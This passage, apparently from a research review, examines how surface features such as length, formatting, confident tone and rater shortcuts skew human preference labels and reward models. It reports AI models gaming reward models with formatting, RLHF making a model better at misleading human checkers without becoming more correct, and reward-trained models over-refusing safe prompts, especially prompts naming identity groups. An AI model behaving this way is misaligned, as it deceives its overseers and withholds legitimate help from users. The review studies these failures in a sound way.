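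| Biased pairs added | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 comparisons, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs, and about 100 were enough to create a clear preference for lists. The filtering made this easier because the model could learn about the format only from the added pairs. In ordinary data, the response with a list is sometimes rejected, so a few hundred biased pairs would presumably have less effect.

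Ordinary data can also produce the same preference on its own. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the filtering, the reward model scored the list version higher 92.5% of the time and the bold version higher 89.0% of the time. UltraFeedback's labels are based on four named criteria, including helpfulness, but naming them did not prevent this. ArmoRM, which was also trained on ratings, showed almost no preference for lists (50.5%) but scored bold text higher 98% of the time.

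An assistant trained with a reward model that favors bold text and lists learns to use them more. The effect was strongest when the assistant kept producing new responses for the reward model to score, because adding bold text is easier than improving the content. Deleting all comparisons with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse. Splitting the score during training into one part that tracked the amount of formatting and another kept uncorrelated with it worked better. This brought the win rates for both formats down to about 54% with little change on RewardBench.

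### Edits that change too much

Removing bold text from an answer keeps its wording the same, but making it longer or adding jargon changes the wording too. One short answer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol, so it is also more informative and harder to read. A reward model that scores the longer version higher may be responding to its length, the added information or the more difficult wording.

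The paper's main example of vagueness has a similar flaw. The vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is in paragraphs, a difference that rewriting twice did not remove. Since the reward models chose structured responses 89.5% of the time, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for structure. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, presumably by mistake.

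Edits meant to change the label carry another risk, because the new label may be wrong. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to write 3,000 edits of SNLI items, and the researchers checked 10% of them by hand. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues had advised against automating such edits because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. That is less of an obstacle now, but if the editing model gets a label wrong, a correct answer from the model under test will be marked as an error.

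Even an edit that changes only one feature does not show whether preferring that feature is an error. Zhang and colleagues treat any departure from 50% as bias, which assumes that formatting has no value to the reader. But a numbered list can make a ten-step recipe easier to follow, and the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose structured responses about as often as the reward models did. Comparing models with people is a better standard, but a bias they share would count as agreement. The raters only said which response they preferred, so their answers cannot show whether they found a list useful or merely thought it looked thorough.

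## Surface features that predict human labels

An audit counts which features of a response occur with a win or a high score in feedback that people have already given. Unlike a test with altered examples, it needs no new text or judgements, so it can cover many more labels and raters, including labels that name helpfulness as the criterion. However, an audit can show that long answers win without explaining why.

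### Length and agreement

Two results from 2023 did much to start this work. In the first, *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning was just longer output. They used three datasets that researchers commonly treat as "helpfulness" data, although the labels have very different origins. WebGPT contains human preference labels for long answers to open questions. Stack pairs answers from technical question sites, and the answer with more upvotes is labelled better. RLCD is elicited data, like SNLI, and has no raters. A language model wrote both responses, and the one labelled worse came from a prompt with an added instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

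For each dataset they trained a reward model, used it to train an assistant, and compared the assistant's responses before and after. To measure the gain in reward at equal length, they sorted the responses into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word). They then calculated how much the average reward rose within each bin and averaged these rises, giving more weight to bins with more responses.

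| Dataset | Source of the label | Average tokens, before and after | Total gain in reward | Gain at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human preference | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 (2%) |
| Stack | Upvotes | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 (53%) |
| RLCD | The prompt | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 (27%) |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The 2% not explained by length is a rough estimate, because the answers had grown so much that few bins contained responses from both before and after training. When Singhal and colleagues kept the assistant closer to the original model, that share rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller. The figure for Stack may be higher because its answers were already near the maximum length, so the assistant had little room to lengthen them.

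They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only length and peaks at a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

Assistants trained on this length-only formula beat the original model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Assistants trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models imitating human raters, and they may also favour length. But they can't have been responding only to length. On WebGPT, the length-only assistant wrote 118 tokens on average, about half as many as the one trained with the real reward model. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave longer answers (141 tokens), but these won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the training penalty for drifting away from the original model pushes the assistant towards more descriptive text.

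In all three datasets, the labels favored the longer response only slightly more often than the shorter one, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at between 0.55 and 0.72. Length would therefore have seemed a minor problem to anyone who checked only the labels.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a regression on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF and found that agreement with the user's views predicted which response the worker chose. Asking workers to judge helpfulness therefore did not keep agreement from influencing the labels. It may have weakened the effect, but measuring that would require plain preference labels for the same responses. Choosing the response that agrees with the user is not always a mistake, because users are often right.

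Length is partly a legitimate signal of helpfulness in HH-RLHF. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, the instructions for the helpfulness comparisons listed comprehensiveness among the things to consider, and comprehensive answers are usually longer.

### Five scores for one response

HelpSteer rated verbosity separately to try to keep length out of the helpfulness score. Its raters scored every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024) collected the same ratings for responses from newer models, with at least three raters per response instead of one. The table shows how strongly each property correlates with the helpfulness rating.

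| Property | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Length in characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Verbosity and length are separate rows because verbosity scores depend on the prompt. Two responses of the same length can get different verbosity scores if one prompt called for a single word and the other for an essay.

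If length and helpfulness both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that the longer of two randomly drawn responses had the higher helpfulness rating about 56% of the time. A correlation of 0.08 would mean about 53%. These effects are small, but they aren't comparable to the win rates of longer responses in preference data, because preference labels compare responses to the same prompt, while two randomly drawn responses would usually answer different prompts.

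Wang and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that raters cared about correctness and that verbosity and complexity influenced them less in HelpSteer2 than in the earlier dataset. But longer responses could also explain why the verbosity correlation fell from 0.26 to 0.06. The average response grew from 497 to 1,493 characters between the two datasets. A longer answer often supplies something the others lack when most answers are terse, but extra length adds less when the typical answer is three times as long. Raters with the same habits would therefore produce a weaker correlation.

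The correlations could also reflect a less welcome cause, the halo effect, in which a rater forms one overall impression of a response and then fills in the separate scores to match it. This is an inference that Wang and colleagues do not propose. A halo effect would tie correctness and coherence to helpfulness because a higher score is better on all three scales. It would have little effect on verbosity and complexity, since a response that deserves top marks can be short or long, simple or advanced.

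Some details are compatible with a halo effect. Wang and colleagues report that the four other HelpSteer scores together explain 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its unrounded correlation with helpfulness, 0.8525), so the remaining three scores add only 0.3 percentage points. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness (0.94) is higher than the agreement between raters about helpfulness (0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect). The comparison is loose, because these are different statistics and combining several raters' scores would raise the correlation. But the result is what one would expect if each rater's two scores expressed a single judgement.

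The guidelines may explain some of this. Under them, a correct response must also cover everything the instruction required, and a completely irrelevant response gets 0 for correctness even if every statement in it is true. A rater who followed them would rarely find a response correct but unhelpful.

If raters judged each quality separately, expert vocabulary did little to raise a response's helpfulness score, since complexity barely correlates with helpfulness. If one overall impression drove all the scores, a confident tone could have raised both correctness and helpfulness, and the correlation between them could be mistaken for evidence that raters cared about facts. Correlating one rater's correctness scores with another rater's helpfulness scores would partly test this, but having someone check the facts in the responses would be a better test.

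Wang and colleagues include complexity, which they consider important "because people tend to trust experts more". That is a good reason to expect expert-sounding answers to sway a rater, but trust doesn't make an answer more useful.

The HelpSteer results weakly suggest that the helpfulness score reflects something besides correctness. Leaving helpfulness out of the scores used to train an assistant raised its TruthfulQA result slightly, from 0.561 to 0.575. Leaving out correctness instead lowered its helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10 and made its writing harder to read. These are single training runs, and the TruthfulQA difference is small enough to be chance.

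Separate scores, whatever influenced them, let a developer subtract verbosity when combining them into a single reward. The combined reward for the larger HelpSteer2 model weights correctness at 0.74 and verbosity at −0.33. These weights came from a search for the best result on RewardBench, so they reflect that benchmark more than what the raters wanted. Using the helpfulness score alone lowered the result by only one percentage point.

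HelpSteer2 gives each response its own score, but raters scored the two responses to each prompt one after the other, because Wang and colleagues wanted a much better response to get a clearly higher score. The second score could therefore depend on a comparison with the first response.

### Pairs that a reward model has to memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models trained on human labels and asked which comparisons a model gets right only if they were in its training data.

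They used two datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the responses themselves. In PRISM, 1,400 users scored each response from 1 (least preferred) to 100 (most preferred), and these scores were converted into 57,900 pairs. In the English part of Community, 770 users picked their favourite of four responses, which yields 137,000 pairs. Helpfulness was not the stated criterion in either dataset. PRISM's scores rate overall quality, while Community's labels are ordinary preference labels.

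For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small Llama model on 25 different subsets. Every pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They could then compute

counterfactual memorisation = P(correct choice | pair in the training data) − P(correct choice | pair not in the training data)

where each P is the average probability that the reward models gave to the user's actual choice. Suppose the average is 0.95 for a certain pair when it was in the training data and 0.40 when it was not. Memorisation is then 0.55, and the models evidently learned that pair as an exception. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.93, memorisation is 0.02, because the models could work out the answer from other pairs. A value near zero can also mean that the models were wrong both times, so the researchers examined the two averages separately as well.

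They then trained a small neural network to predict these quantities from 84 features of the responses and from what the datasets record about users and models. They used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the features. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution.

| Feature group | PRISM, pair seen | PRISM, pair not seen | Community, pair seen | Community, pair not seen |
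|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Who the user was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The margin is the difference between the user's scores for the two responses. In PRISM, a wider margin made the reward models much more confident about pairs they had seen but hardly helped them with new pairs, except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models waste memory on easy pairs instead of memorising the close and controversial ones.

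That conclusion depends on what "easy" means. A user who scores one response 95 and the other 5 may have a strong personal reason that nobody else shares. If so, the pair is hard to predict, and a model can only memorise it. The training procedure for PRISM also took the margin into account, which may have caused some of the effect. The same pattern appeared in Community, where training did not use margins, but Community records only the user's favourite, so the researchers had to estimate margins from prompts that several users had answered.

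Their second finding concerns how each dataset was made. The first responses in PRISM conversations come from 21 different models, and which model wrote each response was the strongest predictor of users' preferences. The reward models never saw the models' names, so they must have picked up each model's style. They did badly on new pairs in which the user had preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, and they learned such pairs in training as exceptions.

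In Community, where one model wrote everything, the users' backgrounds mattered more. Predictions for unseen pairs were much worse when the user had no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or topics. Almost all of them came from a second wave of recruitment, so the paper treats the effect as an artifact of data collection. But the second wave recruited hardly anyone else, so the data can't separate the effect of the wave from the effect of education. These users may have had different preferences, which a model trained mostly on other people's choices would fail to predict.

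The third finding, which is the most relevant to shortcuts, is that length and complexity counted at least twice as much for new pairs as for familiar ones. Compliance with the user's request showed a similar pattern. The reward models usually got new pairs right when the preferred response was the longer one, but had to memorise the answer when it was the shorter one or a refusal. Among the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the preferred response was often brief and sometimes a single word.

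Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, which goes a little beyond the evidence. Any feature that predicts most labels, even a good one, will mislead a model on the exceptions. A model that has memorised the answer to a familiar pair relies less on general rules there, so it will rely on them more for new pairs. To show that the models rely too heavily on length, someone would have to compare their preference for it with the users' preference.

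Agreement with the user did not stand out as it had in HH-RLHF, and sycophancy contributed almost nothing overall. The reward models did worse on new pairs when only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question, so they were not simply rewarding that acceptance. However, a small language model labelled these features automatically, and accepting someone's framing is different from sharing their opinions.

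The researchers stress that these are associations, not causes. They trained for three rounds to make memorisation easier to see, although accuracy peaked after one. Stopping at the peak would presumably reduce memorisation. A partial repeat with a model three times larger led to the same conclusions.

PRISM starts from scores rather than choices, but length still contributed to predictions, and more than it did in Community. This doesn't make scores worse than choices, because PRISM's responses come from 21 models and differ in length and style far more than the four responses from one model that Community compares.

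### The same cue under different criteria

In PRISM and Community, long and compliant responses tend to win. Other datasets have the same cues pointing the other way.

*UNMASK* audits RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark for reward models, for shortcuts. GPT-4o read samples of the data without the labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short computer test such as "more than 300 words". The audit kept patterns that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another. It measured their strength with an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent.

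| Subset | Pattern in the response | Associated label | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 | 82% |
| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 | 81% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.8 | 47% |

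The first row implies that about 42% of the shorter responses in Focus were rejected, compared with 82% of the longer ones. This is the opposite of the format bias that Zhang and colleagues found in reward models, though *UNMASK* presents it as further evidence of that bias. A reward model that favours long answers and bullet points would score worse on this subset, and one that simply favours short answers would score better. The audit looked only at the data, so it is unknown whether any reward model's score is affected in this way.

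The Safety result is less suspicious than its odds ratio makes it look. If a prompt asks for someone's personal information, a refusal is often the right response, and refusals contain apologies. An apology is therefore closely tied to the behaviour the subset is meant to test, much as "amazing" is tied to the sentiment of a film review. On another subset, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions, none of 95 proposed patterns predicted the label. That subset may be free of shortcuts, or its cues may be too subtle for a one-line test to detect.

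The harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, where the less harmful response wins, shows how a labelling criterion can itself create a surface cue. Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the winning responses. Only about 12% were what Anthropic presumably wanted, such as a refusal on safety grounds or an explanation of why the request was harmful. Around 44% were failures, including nonsense and replies based on a misunderstanding of the question. The remaining 44% were harmful, but less so than the alternative.

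A model trained on such data can learn that responses are more likely to be preferred if they apologise or fail to understand. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 on all of HH-RLHF, it used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses to test prompts and refused 34% of the safe prompts in a test for needless refusals. Both figures were 0.1% when they trained it on the helpfulness comparisons alone.

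The refusals also depended on which group the prompt mentioned. Terms like "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness ones. The trained model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those with the word "older". A model can use an identity term in the prompt to predict that an apology is likely to be the preferred response, and partial-input baselines would miss this cue too. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained an identity term lowered GPT-2's refusal rate on safe prompts to 23% but did not improve the results for Pythia, another of the three models in the study.

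These problems come from a different criterion, so they should not be counted against helpfulness labels. The audit also does not show that the helpfulness comparisons are free of problems, because Chehbouni and colleagues counted words and topics in them but did not check the winning responses by hand.

UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's ratings of responses for helpfulness and three other criteria. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes how the widely used pairwise version merges these ratings. Of the four responses to each prompt, the one with the highest score becomes the winner, and one of the other three, picked at random, becomes the loser. The resulting pair doesn't record whether the winner was more helpful or only more honest, or how large the score difference was.

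*Helpful or Safe?*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested what these merged labels reflect by scoring 500 random pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A score trained to measure safety matched them on only 45.2%, slightly below chance. The paper concludes that the labels reflect a particular trade-off that puts helpfulness ahead of safety, rather than a universal standard of quality.

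The general point is sound, but the 45.2% is weak support for it. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so the safety score was nearly unrelated to the labels. We would expect the same result if most of the prompts had nothing to do with safety. The general-purpose models' agreement with the labels is also open to doubt, because they and GPT-4 may both favor long, well-formatted answers.

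### Removing a cue without removing quality

If length were only a nuisance, developers could remove its effect by balancing the training data. Singhal and colleagues tried this by arranging the training pairs so that preferred responses were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, and by matching amounts.

| Dataset | Accuracy, original and balanced | Correlation with length, original and balanced |
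|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 |

After balancing, the reward model on WebGPT stopped favouring long answers and became barely more accurate than chance. It may have learned little except length, or the longer answers may really have been better, so that balancing removed some of what made the labels informative. Both explanations fit the accuracy figures. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, presumably because text written under an instruction to be unhelpful differs from ordinary text in other ways that correlate with length.

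More recent fixes change the training method instead of the data. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this promising and cite several examples, including *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) by Ye, Zheng and Zhang, which aims to make reward models rely less on spurious cues. Such a method still needs a way to tell which cues are spurious, and a cue's correlation with the label can't show that.

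Model identity in PRISM can help predict which response a user preferred, even though a response is no better for having come from a particular company. When Verhoeven and colleagues ranked the 21 models by their average reward, the order closely matched the users' own ranking (a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85). A reward model that recognises the style of the more popular models will therefore often choose the response that the user preferred, and users often preferred that response because it was better. In Community, where this cue is absent, the reward models chose correctly 69% of the time, compared with 63% in PRISM. Because the two datasets also differ in their users and in how those users gave their verdicts, this gap doesn't measure how much of the accuracy in PRISM came from recognising the model.

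## Experiments on human raters

Audits of existing labels do not settle whether a confident tone itself sways raters. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first studied what an overall quality score measures, then tested the effect of tone by varying it in the responses.

The first study used 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest came from the original datasets. One group of crowd workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, such as factual mistakes, repetition, irrelevance and refusal of a reasonable request. A regression then estimated how much each marked error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors that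 misrepresented the user's request, had much less effect. Four kinds of error had no effect, but these occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts.

Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall scores under-represent factual accuracy. However, their second study showed that workers miss most factual errors, and a regression underestimates an error's effect when workers mark that error unreliably. The people who gave the overall scores may therefore have cared more about facts than the regression suggests.

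To test attention, some pairs included a response to a different prompt. Workers scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time, so they were reading. But those who marked errors also reported more factual mistakes and self-contradictions in these responses, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Being off topic doesn't make a statement false, so this looks like the halo effect that might also explain the correlations in HelpSteer.

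The workers who marked errors also gave an overall score, and their scores followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, saying that searching for errors changed what people valued. That may be right, but even without priming, two judgements of a text by one person would usually agree better than judgements by two people.

### Confident wording and missed errors

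For the second study, language models wrote 1,500 new responses under hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the writer did not know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language. Separate groups gave overall scores, marked errors, and rated how assertive and complex each response was.

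A change of tone might also change the number of real errors, so the researchers checked 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

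The researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive responses as in the uncertain ones, but crowd workers marked only a third as many in the assertive responses as in the uncertain ones. If all their marks were correct, the workers caught more than half of the errors in uncertain text and about one in eleven in assertive text. Complex language did not have this effect. The workers marked errors at nearly the same rate in complex and simple responses, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

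The researchers' rates are rough because they come from about 60 responses per instruction, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and could see the tone of each response. The crowd's rates come from more responses, and real errors don't easily explain the higher rate for uncertain text, because uncertain responses tended to be shorter and contain fewer factual claims.

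Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality, at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This is weaker evidence of a bias, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer usually is persuasive. The uncertain responses got the lowest quality scores, but many of them were poor answers. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B, a commercial model of the time that had been instructed to sound uncertain, replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead. Outright refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under that instruction.

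*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) changes tone more cleanly, swapping only the words that express certainty, such as "might" or "definitely". It assigns the tone at random, whether or not an explanation contains an error.

Workers in Hosking and colleagues' study saw responses two at a time but scored each one separately, and those who marked errors had a named criterion with a written explanation. Assertiveness still influenced their judgements. So neither an absolute scale nor a named criterion is enough to stop a confident tone from affecting judgements. No group made forced choices between the same responses or rated helpfulness, so either could still reduce the effect. All the responses came from models available in 2023.

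### Workers who save effort

Workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses they checked for errors, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, a worker had to read both responses and look for several kinds of error in each.

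*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that raters who are tired or don't care may fall back on the rule that longer is better. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) measured similar habits, though in workers who wrote test questions rather than judged responses. On the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, 73 workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote 1,225 multiple-choice questions, which they were told to make hard.

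The researchers recorded time and keystrokes and looked for signs that workers were saving effort. Some workers copied wording from the passage or reused the same phrasing across questions. Others took their answers from the first or last sentence, or typed the correct option first. Workers with more of these habits tended to do worse on cognitive reflection tests, whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer.

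These habits left cues in the data. A model tested without the passage answered 42% of the questions correctly, and one tested without the question answered 59% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Such partial-input models did best on questions written by the workers who saved the most effort. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the same kind of habits explain why partial-input baselines succeeded on earlier datasets.

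They also trained models on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on a given habit, and tested them on everyone else's questions. On five of the seven measures, accuracy was 3 to 3.5 points lower than when they chose the training workers at random. Some of this gap may come from harder test questions, because more careful workers write harder questions and the first set-up tested models only on questions by workers with less of the habit.

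Neither the difficulty of a passage nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted these habits. This is weak evidence against the idea that raters take shortcuts because they are tired. But the researchers asked each worker to write no more than 32 questions, which may be too few to tire anyone.

Raters judge responses and don't write them, so the nearest equivalent for them would be to skim both responses and pick the longer one. Developers could check for this by timing each rater and testing whether the fastest raters pick the longer response more often.

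### Expertise, checklists and time

Experts should rely less on surface cues because they can judge the content. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 51 practising lawyers on 30 legal tasks. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to write answers of excellent, good or intermediate quality. When the lawyers compared two answers, they chose the one written to the higher standard 66.9% of the time, but the higher-standard answer was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs.

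To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the length difference reversed. The excellent answer stayed the same, but the model produced a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version's target length was 1,400 words. The lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change and 43.7% of the time afterwards.

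A simple model divides the original advantage into a part Q that stays the same and a part L that changes sign when the lengths are reversed:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for the excellent answer was associated with its length. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining third. L is also not pure bias, because a model that has to write 1,400 words may add useful analysis.

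On other tasks, the same lawyers scored answers with a rubric, a list of specific points legal experts had written for each task. The answer from the higher level got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Yang and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better than the rubrics at detecting differences in quality.

The experiment on length suggests another explanation, that the rubrics may have done worse mainly because they made the lawyers rely less on length. According to the same simple model, lawyers comparing answers of equal length would have chosen the excellent one 57.0% of the time, which is close to the result for the rubrics. This is only a possibility, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and nobody scored the lengthened answers with a rubric.

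The lawyers also spent longer when they used the rubrics. They took a median of 4.7 minutes to score each answer and 1.9 minutes to make each comparison, even though the two answers differed by about 600 words or more in half of the pairs. Any effect of the checklist could therefore be due to the extra time.

Clinicians' choices are also related to how an answer is presented. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,168 comparisons by clinicians who had also rated both answers. They measured how well different properties predicted the choice, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588. All the properties combined scored 0.731.

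Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the clinicians' preferences than safety does. But completeness is arguably not a surface feature, because a medical answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe. The two groups also overlap a great deal, since their separate figures add up to far more than 0.731. Clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated lower for accuracy (2.1% of cases) or harmlessness (4.0%). So there is little sign that presentation led them to choose answers they knew were worse, though it may also have influenced their ratings.

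People can still misjudge answers when they have a few minutes and a precise question. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a question-answering test and by 18.3% on programming problems.

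"Helpful" is a much looser criterion than "correct". For *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) asked three people to relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF and explain each decision. Like the original instructions, theirs did not strictly define "helpful" or "harmless". Among the disagreements they analysed, 37% came from different thresholds for how good a response had to be, 29% from different criteria, and only 2% from clear mistakes.

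Instructions can also direct raters towards a surface feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their crowd workers to pay close attention to the "content and formatting" of the responses. This may help explain why those workers chose structured responses about as often as the reward models did.

### Choices that raters did not recognise

Raters' explanations may not reveal why they chose as they did. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected. Fifty crowd workers each picked the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, they had to justify the decision on a new page that showed only one response. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

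Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. One worker had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the worker praised its "specific and accurate information".

The other 91% includes very different reactions. In 69 cases, the explanation fitted the response the worker had chosen, which suggests that the worker still had it in mind. In 42 cases, the worker defended the swapped response, and the remaining 71 explanations were too vague to classify. Some workers who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Language models did most of the classification, although Wu reports checking it by hand.

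Wu treats the undetected swaps as a source of corrupted labels, but the workers made their choices before the swap, and nobody swaps responses in ordinary data collection. The experiment is better evidence about raters' explanations. A rater who says a response won because it was accurate may be inventing the reason, which is also a problem for the explanations that Yeh and colleagues collected.

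Wu's workers agreed with the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unstable. Part of the disagreement may come from asking different questions, since the original workers judged helpfulness or harmfulness and Wu's simply chose the better response.

### Unreliable labels and length

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the HH-RLHF training pairs and training two small reward models on the result. This test did not use the labels from the human experiment. The accuracy figures below are for the smaller model.

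| Labels swapped | Loss of accuracy (points) | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell slowly, but the average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses had halved once 16% of the labels were wrong (33% for the larger model). Wu regards this as damage that doesn't show up in accuracy, but correct training should produce some of this narrowing. If raters choose response a over response b 90% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model must have a score gap of 2.2 to predict that rate. Randomly swapping 16% of the labels lowers the rate to 77%, which requires a gap of only 1.2, though the better response still gets the higher score.

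The growing correlation with length is harder to dismiss. The random swaps weakened the link between length and the label along with every other link, but the reward models followed length more closely as the share of wrong labels rose to 30%. This is probably because length is easier to learn from poor data than the quality of the content.

When half of the labels are wrong, they carry no information. In that case, the ordinary correlation between the reward model's scores and response length was 0.15, but the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, was 0.39. Wu describes a rise from 0.16 to 0.39, which mixes the two measures. Still, the model can't have learned from random labels that people like long responses, so the ordering must have come from the model itself or from the training process. A reward model that favours length is therefore not proof that its raters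 did. Inconsistent raters can strengthen this preference without having it themselves, whether they are asked about helpfulness or preference.

Labelling errors did the most harm on close pairs, where a forced choice is also most arbitrary. Swapping the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences on test pairs, compared with 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps and 20% for a random 30%.

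However, real raters' errors may not be random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistency skewed the results in particular directions in two feedback datasets. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the errors did not cancel out even on a numerical scale.

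## Ratings and preferences for the same responses

Researchers need both ratings and preferences for the same responses to find out whether the format of a judgement matters. The main reason to expect a difference is that preference labels force annotators to choose between responses.

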